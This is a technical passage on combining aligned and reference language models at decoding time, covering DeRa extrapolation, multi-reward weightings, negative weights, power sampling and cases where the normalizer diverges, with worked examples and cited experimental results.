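At every step, a language model computes one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are called logits, and the softmax function exponentiates them and divides by the sum to get probabilities. Logits are thus log probabilities up to a constant, and a product of powers becomes a weighted sum. With h_1 for the logits of the aligned model and h_ref for those of the reference, DeRa draws the next token from

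softmax( λ h_1 + (1 − λ) h_ref )

Both models then read the extended text, and the process repeats until the response ends. Running two models takes about twice the time and memory of running one. Liu and colleagues also tried combining the parameters of the two models into a single network, which avoids the extra time and memory but performed worse. They also suggest saving computation by using DeRa to find a promising λ, then tuning a new model at that coefficient only.

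Because DeRa normalizes at every token instead of once over whole responses, it leaves out the factor O, the sum of π_ref^{1−λ} · π_1^λ over everything that could follow a token, just as token-by-token mixing of two tuned policies does. For λ between 0 and 1, DeRa therefore gives too much probability to tokens that lead to disagreement between the models. Above 1, the factor is at least one and grows with disagreement, so DeRa gives these tokens too little. If A and B again share a first token and C and D share another, the error at λ = 2 is small. Mixing token by token gives A a probability of 0.809 instead of 0.821, and C 0.185 instead of 0.173. Longer responses leave more room for disagreement. Hunt and colleagues derived a correction for control, the Divergence Correction, but it covers weights b and 1 − b with b between 0 and 1, so as stated it applies only to interpolation. They also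 tried a version that needs less computation, which learns the correction at b = 1/2 and scales it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. It did almost as well on all but one of their control tasks.

### Comparisons with retrained models

Liu et al. (2024) tested how much the approximation matters by tuning separate models at several coefficients β/λ and comparing each with the mixture at the same λ. They wanted to see whether the mixtures could guide the choice of β, and didn't expect an exact match.

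The first test used a reward that they knew exactly. They trained T5-small, a small language model, to summarize news articles, and then tuned it by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. The reward was 0 for a summary with a length between 40 and 50, and −1 for any other. Mixtures and retrained models got similar rewards across the values of λ, and their summaries had similar length distributions. The reward did not measure quality, and a model could get the full reward by copying the article up to the right length. When another language model, PaLM 2, compared the summaries with the reference model's, both the mixtures and the retrained models did worse as λ rose. The mixtures therefore reproduced the loss of quality from a weak penalty as well as the gain in reward.

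In a second test, closer to ordinary practice, Liu and colleagues tuned the larger T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts, with β = 0.1 and a reward model fitted to human preferences. They varied λ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to penalty coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. For each of 1,000 test posts, PaLM 2 chose between summaries from two models, shown in random order. The win rates of mixtures and retrained models were generally close, even above λ = 1. In both cases, some values of λ above 1 beat the aligned model, which indicated that the original penalty had been too strong. With a model tuned by DPO, the mixtures instead indicated that a stronger penalty would be better.

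Pairwise accuracy, a finer measure, showed a difference. It is the share of human comparisons in which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log probability per token than the rejected one. The mixtures and the retrained models had close accuracies at small λ, but the gap widened as λ increased. Liu and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation, where they expect the token-by-token rule to be a poor approximation. But the retrained models are also approximations, and nobody knows how far each was from the true optimum, so the gap doesn't show which procedure is closer to the exact mixture. Similar win rates are weaker evidence of agreement, because quite different distributions can have the same win rate.

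The third test used Zephyr-7b, an open chat model tuned with DPO at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues tried λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The original model, at λ = 1, was close to the best score, and λ = 0.5 did nearly as well. They reasoned that a stronger penalty might preserve skills that preference tuning tends to damage, such as arithmetic, without much loss in conversation quality, so they retrained the model with β doubled to 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it scored 30.02 percent, against 12.74 for the original and 36.47 for the untuned reference. The MT-Bench result supports using DeRa to choose a coefficient. The GSM8K result supports the reasoning about β more than the mixture itself, since that comparison included no mixture.

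Large values of λ also degraded the text. Asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr-7b gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but it ran words together and its sentences began to lose coherence. In another demonstration, a version of PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding any of its own. It added some at λ = 0.011 and fewer at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments verbatim and inserted stray characters.

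### Extrapolation in larger models

Later work has applied DeRa to newer language models and, in *DeRaDiff* (2026), to image generators. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested DeRa at λ = 2 on four models after DPO. The table gives win rates in percent on two instruction-following benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for response length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, λ = 1 | AlpacaEval 2, λ = 2 | Arena-Hard, λ = 1 | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 |
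|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.38 | 4.50 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.44 | 4.50 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.20 | 36.53 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 20.16 | 28.63 | 26.2 | 36.3 |

Extrapolation helped both larger models considerably. The evidence for the smaller ones is less reliable. Their AlpacaEval 2 entries at λ = 2 are identical, as are their unadjusted win rates of 4.97, which suggests a copying error in at least one row.

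The gains for Qwen2.5-7B are larger than a change of β can explain. Its DPO model in the table used β = 0.01, so λ = 2 corresponds to β = 0.005. In a separate test of training settings, the same researchers ran DPO at β = 0.005 with the same learning rate and got 26.94 on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.7 on Arena-Hard, well below the mixture's 36.53 and 58.0. The most likely reason is that training didn't reach the optimum. The optimum doesn't depend on the learning rate, yet raising the learning rate tenfold at β = 0.005 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 6.09. Setting λ = 2 doubles the log ratio between the aligned model and the reference, whatever that ratio is, but halving β does so only if training reaches the optimum both times. The mixture is still optimal for the reward implied by the aligned model, but here its scores were a poor prediction of the results of retraining.

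Extrapolation can also worsen the damage that tuning does. Zhu, Zhang and Wang built a model with adjustable strength using a single set of parameters. They inserted a copy of the network's first layer, initially set to have no effect, and applied DPO to that layer alone. The network processes each text with and without the new layer, and λ sets how the two sets of logits are combined. Llama3.1-8B's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 24.4 at λ = 1 to 34.3 at λ = 2, but Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score fell from 82.22 at λ = 0 to 72.71 at λ = 1 and 65.50 at λ = 2. Its MT-Bench score for the second turn of a conversation also fell, from 7.01 to 6.70 and then to 5.58. Zhu and colleagues blame the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations.

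With ordinary DPO on the whole network, the second-turn score of the same base model went up instead, from 7.01 to 7.80 at λ = 1 and 8.28 at λ = 2. In both cases, extrapolation moved the score further in the direction that tuning had moved it. This doesn't always happen. The GSM8K score of Llama3.1-8B rose from 57.01 to 60.65 at λ = 1, then fell to 54.74 at λ = 2. An adjustable λ offers a remedy that retraining at a single β doesn't, because λ can differ between turns. With λ = 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second, Qwen2.5-7B had a second-turn score of 7.71.

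### Training a model to match the mixture

A developer can avoid the cost of running two models by training a third one to imitate their mixture, a procedure called distillation. Zhu, Xie and colleagues did this with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and a version of it that other developers had tuned further on math problems. The tuned version solved more problems and wrote shorter solutions. After only 200 training steps for each λ, the distilled models gave these results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

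| Model | Correct answers (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.00 | 12,602 |
| λ = 0.5 | 38.33 | 10,678 |
| Tuned model | 37.50 | 8,520 |
| λ = 1.5 | 41.25 | 8,091 |
| λ = 2 | 37.50 | 7,441 |
| λ = 5 | 31.25 | 6,297 |
| λ = 10 | 29.58 | 6,004 |

The solutions kept getting shorter up to λ = 10, but accuracy peaked at λ = 1.5. The competition has only 30 problems, so the best model's lead over the tuned one is about one problem. The drop in accuracy at large λ is clearer. The log ratio evidently rewards brevity as well as correctness, and beyond some point favoring shorter solutions lowers accuracy.

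Zhu, Xie and colleagues also repeated the procedure, using the model distilled at λ = 2 as the new aligned model. Mixing a mixture with the same reference multiplies the two values of λ, so a second round at λ = 2 should be equivalent to λ = 4 and a third to λ = 8. The third round's accuracy was 14.58 percent, about half that of a single round at λ = 10. Distillation errors probably accumulated, because each new round doubles the earlier errors along with the log ratio.

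Yang and colleagues use the mixture in on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes the responses and a teacher model supplies a probability for each token. Ordinary on-policy distillation minimizes KL(π‖π_1), where π_1 is the teacher. Since the teacher is the optimal policy for the reward log(π_1/π_ref) at β = 1, this is the same as KL-penalized tuning on that reward. Multiplying the reward by λ makes the mixture π_λ the optimum. When the teacher was a version of the student tuned further by reinforcement learning, values of λ below 1 gave students with accuracy and response length between those of the reference and the teacher. With λ above 1, students surpassed their teachers in mathematics and programming. One student outperformed several specialized teachers at once. Extrapolating the parameters, which the researchers tested for comparison, did not achieve this consistently.

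*RISE* (2026) applies the same extrapolation to a model's own training history. The reference is an earlier version of the model, and π_1 is the version after a further round of reinforcement learning. The student minimizes its divergence from the mixture, which splits into

KL(π‖π_λ) = λ KL(π‖π_1) − (λ − 1) KL(π‖π_ref) + log Z

For λ above 1, the second term has a minus sign, so the student is rewarded for moving away from the earlier version while staying close to the newer one. *RISE* also considers extrapolating the parameters instead of the logits. That yields a single model whose predictions at different positions are consistent with each other, but the developer has to build the extrapolated network and run it at every training step.

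### Why a fixed λ can go too far

In *D²-OPD*, Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) point out that a mixture with any fixed λ above 1 can give substantial probability to tokens that the teacher almost never produces. Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 0.6 under the reference and 0.9 under the teacher. A rare token has a probability of one in ten million under the reference and one in ten thousand under the teacher, and a third token takes the rest. The mixture gives the rare token a probability of 7 percent at λ = 2 and 98 percent at λ = 3. Training gives little information about such small probabilities, so the thousandfold increase from reference to teacher may be noise. Tokens like these could explain the broken text that Liu and colleagues saw at large λ. Fang and colleagues suggest that they may also contribute to the longer responses that Yang and colleagues observed under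 stronger extrapolation.

One precaution is to keep λ close to 1. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), for example, uses 1.25 when it runs the method of Yang and colleagues as a baseline. Fang and colleagues instead limit how far the target may move at each token. They require its KL divergence from the teacher to be at most ε, and prove that a set of tokens with total probability ρ under the teacher can then receive at most

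(ε + log 2) / log(1/ρ)

With ε = 0.1, the rare token in the example can receive no more than 8.6 percent, however unlikely it is under the reference. In one test, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, the method averaged 47.19 percent on three mathematics competitions, 9.45 points above the best alternative. The method also changed the direction of extrapolation and the training loss, so the limit accounts for only part of that margin. Because the limit takes effect only at some tokens, the strength of extrapolation varies through a response, and the target no longer corresponds to a single value of β.

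## Several aligned models whose weights do not sum to one

The simplest way to combine two rewards is to add them. Each reward then has a weight of one, and the total weight W = w_1 + w_2 is 2. A developer who trusts the reward models less might give each a weight of 0.25, so that W is 0.5 and the KL penalty has more influence. In both cases, the derivation for two rewards holds until its last step, which requires the weights to sum to one so that the reference model cancels.

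### The general formula

Each tuned policy still contributes a factor (π_i/π_ref)^{w_i}. With M rewards and W = Σ_i w_i, collecting the powers of π_ref gives

π_w(y) = π_ref(y)^{1−W} · Π_i π_i(y)^{w_i} / Z

Liu and colleagues derived this formula for any number of rewards. When the weights sum to one (W = 1), it reduces to the product of the tuned policies alone. With a single aligned model (M = 1), it is DeRa's mixture of that model with its reference. To apply it token by token, a developer adds the weighted differences w_i(h_i − h_ref) to the reference model's logits h_ref.

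The exponents sum to one whatever the weights are, because π_ref has exponent 1 − W. Each tuned policy contains one factor of π_ref, so the product of the π_i^{w_i} contains π_ref^W, and multiplying by π_ref^{1 − W} leaves the single factor in the closed form. Because the exponents sum to one, the mixture also doesn't depend on how finely we divide up the responses. Suppose we split C into two responses that differ only in a comma, each with half of C's probability under every model. Each version then gets half of C's probability in the mixture, and the probabilities of the other responses don't change.

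The proof by divergences extends in the same way. For each reward, E_π[r_i] equals β log Z_i − β KL(π‖π_i) + β KL(π‖π_ref). Taking the weighted sum and subtracting the penalty gives

J_w(π) = β Σ_i w_i log Z_i − β · [ Σ_i w_i KL(π‖π_i) + (1 − W) KL(π‖π_ref) ]

The reference enters as one more policy, with weight 1 − W. When W is below 1, the best policy is a compromise between the tuned policies and the reference. When W is above 1, the last term changes sign, so the objective rewards distance from the reference. The objective still has a maximum, because every divergence in the bracket contains the same term, Σ_y π(y) log π(y), and the coefficients of these terms sum to one. The bracket therefore equals KL(π‖π_w) − log Z, which has its only minimum at π_w.

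### Direction and strength

A set of positive weights contains two separate choices. The ratios v_i = w_i/W determine how much each reward matters relative to the others, which we can call the direction. The total W determines how much all of them matter relative to the penalty, which is the strength. Since r_w = W · Σ_i v_i r_i, π_w is the optimal policy for the normalized weights v_i at coefficient β/W, just as λ changed β to β/λ for a single reward. We can also build it in two steps, by first mixing the tuned policies with the normalized weights to get π_v and then mixing π_v with the reference:

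π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^{1−W} · π_v(y)^W

In the example with four responses, keeping the two weights equal and changing only the strength gives these policies:

| Weights | W | A | B | C | D | Expected r_1 (same for r_2) | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.27 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.49 | 0.05 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.409 | 0.045 | 1.66 | 0.17 |
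| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.623 | 0.008 | 1.88 | 0.50 |

The last row has a residual exponent of −1, so its mixture is π_1 · π_2/π_ref, normalized. The odds of C against A are (2/3) · 2.25^W. When W is below 0.5, A and B are each more likely than C, as they are under the reference. The three responses are equally likely at W = 0.5, and C is the most likely when W is larger.

Mixing token by token is much less accurate when W is large. Suppose again that A and B begin with the token x, and C and D with the token y. As W increases from 1 to 2, the correct probability of C rises from 0.409 to 0.623, but the token-by-token mixture lowers it from 0.254 to 0.185. The expected value of each reward under this mixture also falls slightly, from 1.55 to 1.53. Doubling the weights strengthens the tuned policies' shared preference for x, even though no response that begins with x does well on both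 rewards.

### Leaving out the reference

A developer who adds up weighted logits from the tuned models when the weights do not sum to one samples from the normalized product Π_i π_i^{w_i} instead of π_w. This product contains π_ref^W instead of π_ref. At w = (1, 1), it counts the reference twice and gives (0.234, 0.234, 0.526, 0.006) instead of (0.185, 0.185, 0.623, 0.008).

There are two ways to describe the error. In the first, the product is the optimal policy, at the original β, for the reward

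r_w(y) + β(W − 1) · log π_ref(y)

so the developer has added a reward for responses that the reference model already finds likely. If W is below 1, the extra reward is for unlikely responses. In the second description, the product is the normalized-weight mixture raised to a power, Π_i π_i^{w_i} ∝ π_v^W, which amounts to sampling whole responses from π_v at temperature 1/W. Squaring (0.273, 0.273, 0.409, 0.045) and normalizing gives the probabilities above.

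In the example, the mistake lowers the objective by only 0.02 from its optimal value of 3.26, because the reference probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.5. Two long texts can differ in reference probability by many orders of magnitude, and then the extra term can outweigh the rewards. The mistake is worse when W is below 1. As W goes to zero, the correct mixture approaches the reference model, while the product approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, which for a language model means random tokens.

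The product also depends on how we divide the responses. If C comes in two equally likely versions, the product at w = (1, 1) gives them a total of only 0.357, down from 0.526, while the correct mixture still gives them 0.623. Most answers can be phrased in many ways, so when W is above 1 the product penalizes answers with more phrasings.

If the reference is left out, the strength W has no effect under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The combined logits are Σ_i w_i h_i = W · Σ_i v_i h_i, and multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change which is largest. Weights of (0.25, 0.25) and (1, 1) therefore produce the same text. A developer who raises W and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the rewards have reached their limit.

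### Sampling from powers of a model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, deliberately raise a model's distribution to a power. They propose drawing responses from p^α, where p is a language model not tuned by reinforcement learning and α is above 1. Leaving the reference out of a mixture gives the same kind of target, with p = π_v and α = W. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that p^α is the optimal policy when the reward is log p(y) and the KL penalty is taken relative to p itself with coefficient 1/(α − 1).

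Karan and Du stress that sampling each token at temperature 1/α doesn't produce p^α, because the power applies to whole responses. Tomihari and Sato give the exact difference. Let H_a be the Rényi entropy of order α of the continuations of token a, which measures how spread out they are. Replacing the token temperature with a power on whole responses multiplies the odds of a against b by exp((1 − α)(H_a − H_b)). When α > 1, this favors tokens with a few likely continuations over tokens with many unlikely ones. In the example, squaring π_v token by token gives x a probability of 0.590, but squaring it over whole responses gives 0.468, because the continuations of x split evenly between A and B, while C follows y nine times out of ten.

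Karan and Du sampled approximately from p^α using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version according to the relative probabilities of the two. The normalizer cancels in the comparison. The same procedure would work for any geometric mixture, with or without the reference, and could in principle correct the errors that token-by-token mixing introduces.

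On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 49.6 percent right with ordinary sampling, 69.0 percent with a low token temperature and 74.8 percent with power sampling at α = 4. A version tuned by reinforcement learning on similar problems got 78.5 percent. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, power sampling got 57.3 percent and the tuned version 53.7 percent. The low token temperature accounts for most of the improvement on MATH500, and Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution with many parallel drafts, and reports equal or better accuracy and speedups of up to 17.6 times.

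These results might suggest that leaving out the reference is harmless or even useful when W is above 1. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from models trained toward π_base^α · exp(r/β), where π_base is the starting model. A mixture without its reference has this form with α = W, but leaving out the reference ties α to the strength of the rewards, while these experiments varied the two separately. Relying more on the task reward improved both accuracy and stability. Slight sharpening (α = 1.25) sometimes helped on harder problems, but only marginally.

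Mittal and colleagues trace the instability to response length. Each additional token can only lower a response's log probability, so rewarding log probability favors short responses. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own log probability alone, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 58.3 percent to 63.5 percent at the best checkpoint, then fell to 19.6 percent by the end of training. When they computed the log probability over a fixed number of tokens, regardless of where the response ended, final accuracy was 60.0 percent. Karan and Du's sampled responses, by contrast, were slightly longer than the base model's. Mittal and colleagues attribute the success of sampling methods to limited computation, which keeps those methods from fully optimizing the objective. On harder competitions with a stronger model, they found that power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling.

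The extra reward helps on a task when likely responses also tend to be good. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain from raising a distribution to a power depends on the covariance between the true reward and the log probability. In the example, C has the highest combined reward but a lower reference probability than A and B, so counting the reference twice reduces the expected value of each reward from 1.88 to 1.80.

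### The whole trade-off surface

A policy is efficient if no other policy does at least as well on every expected reward with no greater divergence from the reference, and strictly better on at least one of these. The efficient policies are exactly the mixtures π_w with non-negative weights of any sum, together with the limits they approach as the weights grow without bound. A developer can therefore reach or approach every efficient policy by varying both the strength and the direction of the weights.

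Every π_w is efficient for the same reason as with a single reward: no other policy has as high a J_w. Conversely, every efficient policy is π_w for some non-negative weights, except in a limiting case. An arithmetic mixture of two policies has the average of their expected rewards, because expected reward is linear in the policy. Its divergence from the reference is at most the average of theirs, because KL divergence is convex. The set of attainable combinations of expected rewards and divergence, together with all combinations worse than an attainable one, is therefore convex, and efficient policies lie on its boundary. Through any boundary point of a convex set we can draw a plane that has the whole set on one side. The slopes of this plane give non-negative coefficients for the rewards and the divergence such that the efficient policy maximizes the weighted sum of rewards minus the weighted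 divergence. If the divergence coefficient is positive, we can rescale all the coefficients until it equals β, so the policy must be π_w for the rescaled reward weights. A divergence coefficient of zero corresponds to the limit of infinite weights.

The rescaling can produce any total, so weights that sum to one don't cover all the efficient policies. With two rewards, the efficient policies form a two-dimensional surface, and the mixtures with W = 1 form a curve on it. In the example, the divergence along that curve ranges from 0.17 at equal weights to 0.47 at either end. Suppose a developer allows a divergence of up to 0.26 and wants to treat the rewards equally. The only policies on the curve with a divergence of 0.26 favor one reward by about three to one. Equal weights with W = 1.3 reach the same divergence and give 1.73 on both rewards, compared with 1.66 at W = 1.

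Like the closed form, the result assumes that the policy can be any distribution. The policies that a particular network can represent need not form a convex set, and some of the best among them may not be optimal for any weights.

### How many policies a developer needs

Decoding-time mixing makes every point on the surface available, but someone still has to test the policies before users get them. Developers who can't run several models at once also have to train a separate model for each choice of weights. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, asked how few policies can serve all weightings approximately. They define a portfolio as a set of policies such that, for every set of non-negative weights summing to one, at least one policy π in the set satisfies

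J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · (best value for w) − δ

Small portfolios are possible because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the weights, so a policy that is optimal for one weighting loses value only gradually as the weights move away from it. In the example, with only π_1 and π_2, the loss at equal weights is 0.40. Adding the equal-weight mixture reduces the largest loss over all weightings with W = 1 to 0.11, about 7 percent of the best value at the weighting where that loss occurs.

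For d rewards, Kim and colleagues prove that a portfolio of at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^{d−1}

policies is enough, where μ and α (here a tolerance, not a power) set the precision. The relative error ε is at most 2μ. The absolute error δ is at most 3dα times the largest total of absolute expected rewards, plus 2μ times the largest penalty that any policy under consideration can incur. The guarantee is loose. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 557 policies for two rewards and about 232,000 for three. The penalty term is a further weakness, since a policy that concentrates on a very unlikely response can incur an enormous penalty, so the guarantee means little unless the policies under consideration stay fairly close to the reference.

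Their algorithm, PALM, usually needs far fewer policies. It lays out a grid of weightings and optimizes a policy for one of them at a time. The best attainable value is convex in the weights because it is a maximum of linear functions of them. Between weightings that PALM has already solved, it therefore can't exceed the linear interpolation of their values. PALM skips any grid point where an existing policy comes close enough to this upper bound, and at the end it discards redundant policies. The table gives the largest portfolio that Kim and colleagues report for each task.

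| Task | Rewards | How they obtained policies | Grid points | Policies optimized | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 2 | Tuning the whole model | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | Mixing at decoding time | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | Mixing at decoding time | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | Tuning a small set of added parameters | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

On test weightings, these portfolios generally had a smaller worst-case loss than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights, with a few exceptions among the smallest portfolios. The comparison favors PALM somewhat, because PALM selected its portfolio from a larger set of optimized policies, while the alternatives optimized only the policies they used. But replacing PALM's grid with an evenly spaced one that required a similar number of optimized policies also generally gave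 worse results. The HelpSteer models had no KL penalty, so the mixture formula doesn't apply to them, though the portfolio guarantee does.

Evenly spaced weights can produce a redundant policy, as one of the Safety Alignment portfolios shows. For a question about killing rabbits for fun, the response at weights (0.5, 0.5) was nearly identical to the one at (0, 1), while the weights PALM selected, about (0.70, 0.30), gave a response unlike those at either end. These policies used greedy decoding, which gives one response per prompt, so the text changes only when the weights cross a threshold.

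Kim and colleagues fix the total weight at one, so their portfolios cover different balances between the rewards but only one overall strength. We can extend the guarantee to other strengths by adding a reward that is zero for every response. If the real rewards have total weight W, the zero reward takes the remaining 1 − W, so the portfolio covers every total up to one. Multiplying the real rewards by a constant c beforehand raises this limit to c. The zero reward adds one dimension to the bound on the portfolio's size, and the absolute error grows with the rescaled rewards.

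## Negative weights

A developer who has a model tuned toward something they want less of, such as long answers, can give it a negative weight. The derivation of the general formula, in which each tuned policy has exponent w_i and the reference has 1 − W, does not require positive weights. A negative w_i adds −|w_i| r_i to the combined reward and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. The resulting policy favors responses that score low on r_i but remains near the reference.

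In the example with four responses, giving r_2 a weight of −1 and r_1 a weight of 0 makes W = −1. The reference then has exponent 2, and the mixture is π_ref²/π_2, normalized. It gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.555, 0.035, 0.041 and 0.370. Up to normalization, each of these is the response's reference probability divided by exp(r_2). A and D both have r_2 = 0, the lowest possible value, so they keep their reference odds of 3 to 2. B and C become rare but still have positive probability.

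The expected r_2 falls from 1.27 under the reference to 0.19 under the mixture, at a divergence of 0.43. A policy that gave only A and D, at the same odds, would reduce the expected r_2 to zero, but its divergence would be 0.69 and its objective would be 0.08 lower. The mixture approaches that policy only as the weight goes to minus infinity.

Reversing every choice in the preference data and tuning again would also produce the mixture π_ref²/π_2. In the Bradley-Terry model, swapping the preferred and rejected responses changes the sign of every reward difference, so this mixture is the optimum of DPO on the reversed data.

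With weights (2, −1), the reference cancels and the mixture is proportional to π_1²/π_2, which gives (0.974, 0.000, 0.023, 0.003). C is less likely than under r_1 alone because it scores well on both rewards. Its factor stays at 81/9 = 9, while the factor for A rises from 16 to 256.

When the weights have different signs, their sum W no longer measures how far the optimal policy moves from the reference. The weights (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) both sum to one, but the first pair gives a divergence from the reference of 1.09 and the second gives 0.17. The weights (1, −1) sum to zero, but they give a policy proportional to π_ref · π_1/π_2, which is (0.920, 0.004, 0.038, 0.038), rather than the reference model.

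### What the reference term does

The expected combined reward is linear in π whatever the signs of the weights, and the penalty β · KL(π‖π_ref) is strictly convex. The objective is therefore strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum, and exactly one if the set of responses is finite. Writing the objective in terms of divergences leads to the same conclusion, because the coefficients, including the residual 1 − W, sum to one even when some are negative.

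Without the reference term, the guarantee depends on the weights. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, combine models by minimizing Σ_i w_i KL(π‖π_i) at each token. The π_i can be different models or one model with different prompts. Their theorem requires W to be positive, and expanding the logarithms shows why:

Σ_i w_i KL(π‖π_i) = W · KL(π‖q) + constant, where q(y) ∝ Π_i π_i(y)^{w_i/W}

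If W is positive, the minimum is at π = q. If W is negative, minimizing the sum means maximizing a KL divergence, which Dekoninck and colleagues dismiss as meaningless without further constraints. On a finite set, a solution still exists, but it puts all the probability on a response that is least likely under q. With w = (0, −1), for example, the policy farthest from π_2 always answers D. If W is zero, the sum is linear in π, so some policy that always gives the same response minimizes it.

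The condition is therefore correct for the problem they pose. The KL-penalized problem always satisfies it, because the reference has weight 1 − W, which brings the total to one. Dekoninck and colleagues do something similar with classifiers that score text for some attribute. They pair each classifier's divergence term with a term of opposite sign for the divergence from the uniform distribution. The pair adds nothing to the total weight, so a formula can subtract a classifier with any strength.

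Even when W is positive, the two problems have the same solution only if W = 1 or the tuned policies happen to make the difference vanish. Without a reference term, q depends only on the ratios w_i/W, so the weights (1, −0.5) give the same q as (2, −1). Steering is very strong when the sum W is close to zero. For example, (1, −0.9) is equivalent to (10, −9).

### When the normalizer is infinite

The objective is strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum, but it may have none if there are infinitely many possible responses. If all the exponents are non-negative, the normalizing constant Z is at most one. For two distributions with one negative exponent, Z is at least one and can be infinite.

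A negative exponent can arise in two ways: from a negative weight, or from a positive weight above one, which leaves the reference with a negative residual exponent. Rényi divergences of order above one cover both:

log Σ_y π_1(y)^λ π_ref(y)^{1−λ} = (λ − 1) · D_λ(π_1‖π_ref), for λ > 1

log Σ_y π_ref(y)^{1+u} π_2(y)^{−u} = u · D_{1+u}(π_ref‖π_2), for a weight of −u

The two cases differ only in which model comes first in the divergence. In the first, Z can be infinite because of responses that are much less likely under the reference than under the tuned model. In the second, the responses that can cause this are those much less likely under the tuned model. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* shows that the divergence never decreases as its order rises, so if Z is infinite for some λ or u, it is also infinite for every larger value.

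At order 2, the divergence of P from Q equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the sum of (P(y) − Q(y))²/Q(y) over responses. So the normalizer of π_ref²/π_2 is one plus the χ² divergence of π_ref from π_2. In the example, this normalizer is 3.84, and the normalizer of π_1²/π_2 is 11.10.

Response length gives a simple case of failure. Suppose two models write the same kind of text and differ only in when they stop. After each token, the reference continues with probability 0.5 and the aligned model with probability 0.9, so their responses average 2 and 10 tokens. Each further token multiplies π_1/π_ref by 1.8. The aligned model is therefore optimal for a reward that rises by β log 1.8, or 0.59β, with every token and has no upper limit. In the mixture π_ref^{1−λ} π_1^λ, the total for responses of n tokens is proportional to

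(0.5^{1−λ} · 0.9^λ)^{n−1} = (0.5 · 1.8^λ)^{n−1}

The sum over all lengths is finite only if 0.5 · 1.8^λ is below one, which means λ < log 2/log 1.8 ≈ 1.18. The average length is 10 tokens at λ = 1, 22 at λ = 1.1 and about 185 at λ = 1.17. No optimal policy exists from λ ≈ 1.18 on, where the KL coefficient β/λ is about 0.85β or less. The extra reward for longer responses then outweighs the extra KL penalty, so any policy can be improved on by one with longer responses on average.

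A negative weight can also make Z infinite, which leaves no optimal policy. Suppose the reference model continues with probability 0.5 and π_2, which was tuned for brevity, continues with probability 0.2. With a weight of −u on the brevity reward, the factor for each further token is 0.5 · 2.5^u, which reaches one at u ≈ 0.76, where Z becomes infinite. The brevity reward has an optimal policy at every β because it has a highest value, and low rewards for long responses only make Z smaller. But it has no lowest value, so a negative weight gives long responses rewards with no upper limit, and these can make Z diverge.

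If all the rewards are bounded above and below, Z is finite for any weights, so the length reward that Liu and colleagues used, which was always 0 or −1, could not make Z infinite. Whether a geometric mixture of Gaussian distributions exists depends on their variances.

In practice, language models have a maximum response length, which makes the set of responses finite and guarantees that an optimal policy exists. But if generation stops after N tokens, the exact mixture at λ = 2 gives about 97 percent of its probability to responses that reach the limit, whether N is 100 or 10,000. The aligned model reaches a limit of 100 tokens in only about three of every 100,000 responses. The developer probably meant the limit only as a safeguard, but under the mixture it determines the length of nearly every response.

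Mixing token by token hides the problem because it normalizes at each step. The odds of continuing are then 9^λ to one, so at λ = 2 responses average 82 tokens without a length limit. The lengths follow an ordinary distribution even though there is no exact mixture to approximate.

### Zero probabilities and rare responses

A negative exponent also fails when π_2 gives zero probability to a response that the reference can produce, because π_ref²/π_2 is infinite there. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* treats a positive number divided by zero as infinite. In its example, P = (1/2, 1/2) and Q = (1, 0), so Σ P^α Q^{1−α} is infinite for every order α above one. Summing only over the outcomes that Q allows gives 2^{−α}, which is finite and hides the division by zero. A program that skips zeros when it combines models makes the same mistake.

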